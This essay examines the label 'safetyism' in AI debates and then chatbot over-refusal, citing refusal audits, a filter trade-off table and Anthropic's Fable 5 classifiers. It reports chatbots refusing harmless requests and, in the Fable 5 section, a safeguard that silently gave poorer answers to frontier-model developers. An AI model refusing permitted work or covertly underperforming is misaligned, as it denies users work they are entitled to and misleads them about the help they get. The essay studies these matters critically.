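It helps to keep belief and policy apart. In the same survey, 72% wanted people to give AI safety research a higher priority, which someone could want without wanting to delay anything. In a newer survey that did ask about delay, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), so "decel" would fit most of them too. Neither result shows that researchers refuse trade-offs. Shear, for one, wanted to slow down, but said that if the industry was at a speed of 10 and a pause meant 0, he would aim for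 1 or 2.

### How they respond

Some people reject the name. Jason Crawford (not Matthew Crawford, who wrote about the Californian trail) founded the Roots of Progress newsletter and was the participant in its discussion who thought safetyism and anti-safetyism a false dichotomy. In "A plea for solutionism on AI safety" (2023), he had asked people who favour progress to acknowledge the risks of AI and help solve them. "I don't consider myself to be on the 'safetyist' side", he told a reader in the comments. He agreed with another that it would be bad to centralise control of AI, over-regulate it or pause it.

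Crawford's own complaint about nuclear power fits the 2018 definition quite well. He thinks the mistake was to adopt a review and approval system that gave the regulator no incentive to balance costs against benefits. Politicians will blame an official for an accident but rarely for a reactor that nobody built. An official in that position may act as though safety were sacred without believing it is, so the charge of safetyism is often easier to support against an institution than against a person.

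The discussion also shows how people can use the label to answer one person's argument with another person's views. Crawford told one commenter that he did not expect anyone to make AI safe "in centralized fashion". The commenter replied that "all the AI safetyists believe in a centralized approach" and that Yudkowsky had even suggested using nuclear weapons against countries that tolerated rogue developers. Yudkowsky had actually proposed air strikes on data centres, and said that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent something worse. The proposal is alarming, but it weighs one enormous risk against another, and it has nothing to do with Crawford.

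Other people distrust the word "safety" itself, including some of those most worried about AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, preferred "alignment". He explained why in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 October 2022, before "Against Safetyism" appeared. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the full range of human abilities. Soares thought that people took "AI safety" to mean building a machine that was safe but useless, or never taking any risks. He also objected that people who talk about safety often endorse the precautionary principle, which he considers nonsense, much as Andreessen does.

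Following Yudkowsky, Soares counts an AGI as "safe" if it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He doesn't think anyone should be content with 50%, but he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting that far. He compares the problem to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can make more reliable by running it many times and taking the majority answer. One commenter asked whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing that many people. The question matters because the circuit method works only if the errors are largely independent, and a flaw in an AI's goals would probably turn up in every copy.

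Soares is clearly a doomer and a decel but not a safetyist. In the same post, he expected humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AI and wanted researchers to do and publish less work on making AI more capable. By September 2025 he had co-written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried an NPR story featuring him about "AI Doomers" who wanted to hit the brakes. But someone who held safety sacred would have no reason to argue, as Soares also did, that humanity must eventually build superintelligence because so much of the future's value depends on it.

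Changing the name hasn't helped much. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the people worried about extinction moved from "AI safety" to "AI alignment" after outsiders took over the older term. Outsiders then took over "alignment" too. Yudkowsky tried "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which didn't catch on. The essay says that opponents coined "AI Doomers" and that many of the people given the name find it offensive, though some have adopted it for lack of anything better.

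Another objection to all such labels is that they turn an opinion into a group identity. Someone who puts the risk at 30% can read a good argument and move to 15%, but if that person is known as a "doomer", the same change counts as switching sides, and friends may notice. People who worry about AI tend to know one another, as do people who don't, so the groups are easy to identify and the names last. A longer description, such as "people who put the risk above 80%", is clumsy but specifies the belief in dispute. The objection seems right, though it also applies to "accelerationist", a name that many people chose for themselves.

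In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that people sometimes take him for a pessimist or "doomer" who expects AI to be mostly bad or dangerous, and that he doesn't think this at all. He focuses on the risks because he sees them as the only thing standing in the way of a "fundamentally positive future". This is consistent with his estimate of 10 to 25%, though he is still a doomer in Zuckerman's sense.

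### What Toner concedes

Toner took the criticism more seriously than most. Her essay, published on 12 May 2025 at AI Frontiers and on her Substack, Rising Tide, borrows Postrel's contrast between dynamism and stasis. She describes "safetyists" as people who want to remove every source of risk, "cost-benefit be damned", and says this doesn't fit the AI safety community. Its members like to think in terms of expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, and they are fond of bets with a small chance of a huge payoff.

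But Toner concedes that some of the community's policies are "quite stasist". Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be black, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation. Bostrom argues that to be ready for any such technology, a civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before anyone had invented the technology. Toner says this is probably her least favourite paper on existential risk.

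Toner also criticises the assumption that the fewer leading AI projects there are, the better. She says it went unquestioned for a long time. Another of her examples is the push in 2023 to make companies get a licence before training frontier models. She helped organise two workshops on licensing that August, and they concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least at that time.

Her defence about expected value is correct but incomplete. As with the harm from delay, someone who counts the whole future as the stake can do the sums honestly and still end up supporting worldwide surveillance. Toner comes close to this point in another footnote, where she says that a lot of AI safety thinking fixes on black balls "without seeming to care" how bad the remedies would be in a world that didn't contain any. Ignoring that harm is a mistake, and it resembles what Lukianoff and Haidt described, even in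 someone who believes in weighing trade-offs.

Toner doesn't think this excuses the critics. She argues that a world in which AI had killed or disempowered everyone would not be dynamic either, even if its machines were still active, and that preventing this by massively concentrating power would also be a failure. She prefers measures such as transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits, and she values open models, with some precautions before companies release the most advanced ones. Petti could accept much of this list.

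She also credits Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, with warning about concentrated power. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, so even some of the field's more pessimistic members worry about too much control.

### "Safetyist" beside "doomer" in 2026

Hardly anyone in AI seems to have adopted "safetyist" as a name for themselves, as some have adopted "doomer", and neutral uses are rare. A comment under Swanson's post comes closest, saying that Toner had written a paper praising Anthropic's "more conservative safetyist approach", though the word may be meant as a sneer. Toner and Jason Crawford use the word only to say that it doesn't fit.

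Nobody appears to have counted how often the press uses each label. MIT Technology Review uses "doomer" as an ordinary name for one side of the debate, but the examples of "safetyist" from Swanson, Toner and the Roots of Progress commenters all come from newsletters or the comments beneath them.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X, mostly from the weeks around the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee whose thread of 8 September warning about AI drew at least 173 million views. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and found that each spiked immediately afterwards. Critics called AI safety advocates doomers and woke, and tied them to effective altruism, which some described as a "doomer cult". Many of the most active accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House, though some had no known ties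 to either. Because Johnston found the posts by searching for chosen keywords, the totals can show when an attack became more frequent but not which insult is most common.

Later that month NPR published a guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), which describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies." The people pictured at the top include Sacks, Gebru, Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. The last four all want more restraint on AI companies than Sacks does, but they agree on little else. Hinton and Amodei both see a substantial risk of extinction, Gebru regards talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, and Bannon signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

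## "Safetyism" as a complaint about chatbots that refuse

Most people encounter AI safety when a chatbot refuses a request, not by reading essays about existential risk. If the request was harmless, they may conclude that safety is a kind of prissiness. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request an over-refusal. Over-refusal resembles the campus culture that Lukianoff and Haidt described more than any other part of AI development does, and some critics have made the comparison.

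### Why models refuse harmless requests

One of the two ways developers make a model refuse requests is through training. People or other models rank its possible answers to a request, and the developer adjusts it to give more answers like the preferred ones. If the raters prefer a refusal to instructions for a bomb, the model learns to refuse, and it can also start refusing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In a Gizmodo article that Quartz republished in 2024, Micah Hill-Smith, founder of the research firm Artificial Analysis, gave the example of a law student looking up crimes. A chatbot that had learned to avoid all questions about crime would be useless to that student.

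The other way is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. In both cases the developer has to choose how much suspicion is enough. Suppose that users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that the developer can set a filter in either of two ways:

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
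|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 (90%) | 100 | 1,998 (0.2%) |
| Strict | 990 (99%) | 10 | 19,980 (2%) |

The strict filter lets through 98% of harmless requests, yet about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Moving from loose to strict stops 90 more harmful answers and adds 17,982 over-refusals, or about 200 for each harmful answer stopped. The strict setting is therefore worthwhile if a harmful answer is at least 200 times as bad as a pointless refusal. A tasteless joke surely isn't that bad, but real help with a biological weapon is far worse. A better filter would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but any setting will leave some of each.

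### A common complaint and a rare word

People in effective altruism were worrying about over-refusal before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, as companies released the first popular image generators, one effective altruist argued in an online discussion that blocking offensive pictures in the name of AI safety was theatre, like the showy hygiene measures of the pandemic. This person thought that the companies mostly wanted to avoid liability, that the filters hid what a model could do without changing it, and that people who ran into them would come to dismiss AI safety as a whole. A commenter made the link to campuses, writing that millions of conservatives, libertarians and centrists already disliked a coddling culture that treated offensive language as violence, and saw the same values spreading into AI. Another participant replied that the left was just as annoyed, for example by filters that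 blocked sex education.

The security engineer Alec Muffett, in *Sick of Cancel Culture?*, applied Lukianoff's word "safetyism" to trust and safety. Linking to an October 2023 interview with Lukianoff in Politico, he wrote that civil society had moved from asking what the internet enables people to do towards asking what "the internet should protect us from". He thought users were losing privacy and usefulness as a result. But he was writing about online platforms and did not mention chatbots.

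People who use their own names when they complain about chatbots usually talk about censorship. Jacob Mchangama, who runs a free-speech think tank, and the computer scientist Jules White wrote in TIME that they had asked ChatGPT and Gemini about the comedian Lenny Bruce. Both praised him for challenging social norms but refused to give examples. Bruce had been convicted of obscenity for that material and was posthumously pardoned in 2003. From the left, Reboot worried in early 2025 that someone who urgently needed abortion care, or a parent asking about a queer child, would get a scolding about harmful content.

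The Decoder reported that in September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that passes a user's message to a stricter model when the conversation turns to "sensitive or emotional topics". The company had first presented it as a safeguard for people in acute distress. Paying subscribers were furious, and one quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* wrote that adults deserve to choose a model that fits their own "risk tolerance". The following month Altman defended a plan to allow erotica for adults, saying OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025).

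Signed uses of "safetyism" about chatbot refusals are hard to find. The clearest use is in an anonymous essay from Unhinged AI. *Why Safetyism is the Real Risk* describes every refusal as a boundary on the user's mind and complains that GPT-4 was useless on sensitive topics. It also blames safetyism for delays to medical AI, and so conflates the same two things that Patel accused Andreessen of conflating. Calling the refusals "alignment with corporate risk management" weakens the essay's charge, because a company that refuses requests to avoid bad publicity is protecting its reputation and would stop if refusing became more embarrassing than answering.

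The purest example of a safetyist chatbot is Goody-2, which two pranksters released as a joke in February 2024. It refuses everything. Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots* quotes Wired's report that it would not explain why the sky is blue, in case someone then stared at the sun. Goody-2 fits the 2018 definition exactly because it gives up all usefulness to avoid a trivial danger, which also means no company could sell it.

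### How often chatbots refuse

In an early attempt to measure refusals, Gizmodo put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots in 2024. Gemini declined ten, while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI declined the same three, and Grok declined none. Gemini would not say where Gaza is. Google was then recovering from a scandal over its image generator, which had seemed to avoid drawing white people even when users asked for Vikings or British kings, so Gemini's caution may have been temporary. Gizmodo did not present the test as conclusive, and 20 prompts chosen for controversy can't show how often chatbots refuse ordinary users' requests.

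In October 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues published a much larger audit, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics and asked models to repeat each page word for word, rerunning the requests every two weeks in a system they call AI Watchman. Wikipedia is a sensible choice because its articles should be about as inoffensive as writing on abortion or terrorism can be. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, with the Chinese model DeepSeek in between.

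Most of OpenAI's apparent drop in caution may be a drop in refusals over length. The length of the text was a stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, against 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two models' refusal rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, since GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a long page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Their rates also leave out answers that omit or replace part of the text without saying so, which they found increasingly common in newer models.

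Some of the refusals are hard to defend on any grounds. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged an account of Joe Biden's family as violent because it mentioned the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. GPT-5 declined to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, because it might be defamatory, which is a concern about lawsuits rather than safety.

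Models refused far more often when asked for political criticism. In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models from six companies. The Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, asked each model about leaders and institutions in ten places and classified 13,524 responses. The models refused 14% of requests for a critical protest flyer or satirical poem when the request concerned places where people can freely criticise the government, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% when it concerned places that punish criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

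Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so the other eight models could presumably refuse less often. In one refusal, Claude Opus 4 suggested that a flyer against the Chinese government might put people at risk. That is a reasonable worry about a protester in Beijing, but the Board sent its requests from Australia. The Board also warned that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused.

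Over-refusal can get in the way of safety work too. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment in which four models were asked to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones, over three runs. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave worse or partial answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The experiment tested old models on one task, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can react to words associated with danger even when the task is harmless.

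But chatbots also refuse too little. Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning* describes a test that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published in March 2026. In 18 scenarios set in the United States and Ireland, researchers posed as distressed users who gradually revealed plans for violence. Eight of the ten chatbots typically assisted them, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI generally refused.

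So the industry as a whole hasn't put safety above everything else, since its chatbots answer some requests they should refuse as well as refusing some they should answer. Claude was among the more reluctant chatbots in the tests of both political speech and violence, roughly as one would expect from a strict setting, although the two tests may have used different versions of it.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

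Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict filters. The underlying model is so good at hacking that the company gives a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected organisations. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, or almost anything about biology or chemistry, it passes the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The question "What is protein?" triggered the classifier the day after launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Fortune (2026) reported.

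The company had done this on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway. The margin catches some dangerous requests that look innocent, and someone who finds a small way around the filter usually gets only as far as the requests in that band. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At the end of June it added a classifier to stop a newly reported way around the filters, and acknowledged that this would flag more routine coding.

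Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a false-positive rate for the filters, so it is harder to say how many harmless requests they block. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. That figure includes sessions from the many people who never ask about biology or hacking, and it doesn't separate mistaken switches from correct ones. An Anthropic help page lists the classifiers with the lowest false-positive rates as of September, including biology, but gives no numbers.

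In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches by about 85%, while still generally catching harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good or harm. If people asked much the same questions before and after the change, roughly 85% of the original switches concerned requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can answer, such as questions about lab results and homework. The filters also lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

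Anthropic's defence is that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months until the filters improved. If that's true, accepting the over-refusals allowed an earlier release, and an accelerationist ought to have some sympathy with that decision.

Anthropic had a much weaker defence for another safeguard. It disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that the model would, without notice, give poorer answers to people trying to develop frontier language models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called this "shockingly hostile". The company backed down the next evening and made the safeguard visible. It told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

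### Where the definition fits

The charge of safetyism is most plausible when a refusal protects an adult from offence. A chatbot that won't quote Lenny Bruce gives up historical accuracy to spare users rude words they asked for, so the refusal prevents only discomfort. Safetyism also means refusing to trade safety against other goods, and here the charge fits less well, because companies do relent when customers complain, as OpenAI did over erotica. Altman added that ChatGPT would "prioritize safety over privacy and freedom for teenagers", which sounds more like treating safety as a sacred value. But Haidt himself supports some protections for teenagers, and has since campaigned to keep younger ones off social media.

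The charge of safetyism mostly fails against restrictions on weapons and hacking. These restrictions are meant to prevent mass death or serious crime, and Anthropic openly weighs those risks against usefulness. It acknowledged that its filters would block many harmless requests, called this a trade-off, and narrowed the biology filter two months after the launch. But a user who is switched to a weaker model after asking about protein may see little of this reasoning, so the precaution can still look like dogma.

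OpenAI's stricter model for emotional conversations falls in between. It coddles someone who is merely sad but may prevent the death of someone who is suicidal. The system has to estimate whether a user is sad or suicidal from a few lines of text.

People use the same word for all these cases partly because "safety" has come to cover them. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the meaning in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the concept has spread outward to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and downward to milder ones, such as low mood. Some researchers now want safety benchmarks to include offensive language. A company can therefore describe filters against slurs and against pathogens as the same sort of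 work.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad. They think a broader concept encourages developers to look for harms they would otherwise miss and to specify which ones they mean. The broader concept also sets researchers against each other, and if everything is a safety issue, the word stops meaning much. Their account of the downward creep is persuasive. Existential risk is a less convincing example, because killing everyone is a harm to human health, even if engineers had not previously needed to consider it. Their starting definition is also incompatible with safetyism, since deciding which risks are "unacceptable" already involves a trade-off.

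People who worry about extinction often dislike over-refusal as much as anyone, with the added reason that filters can block their own research. Two LessWrong posts made complaints that could also have come from an opponent of safetyism. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that no clear border separates frontier model development from much of the work on AI safety, and that Anthropic's filters had a record of flagging too much. *The Virtual Mother-in-Law* accepted guardrails against violence and crime but objected to a chatbot that meets unorthodox ideas with moral judgment.
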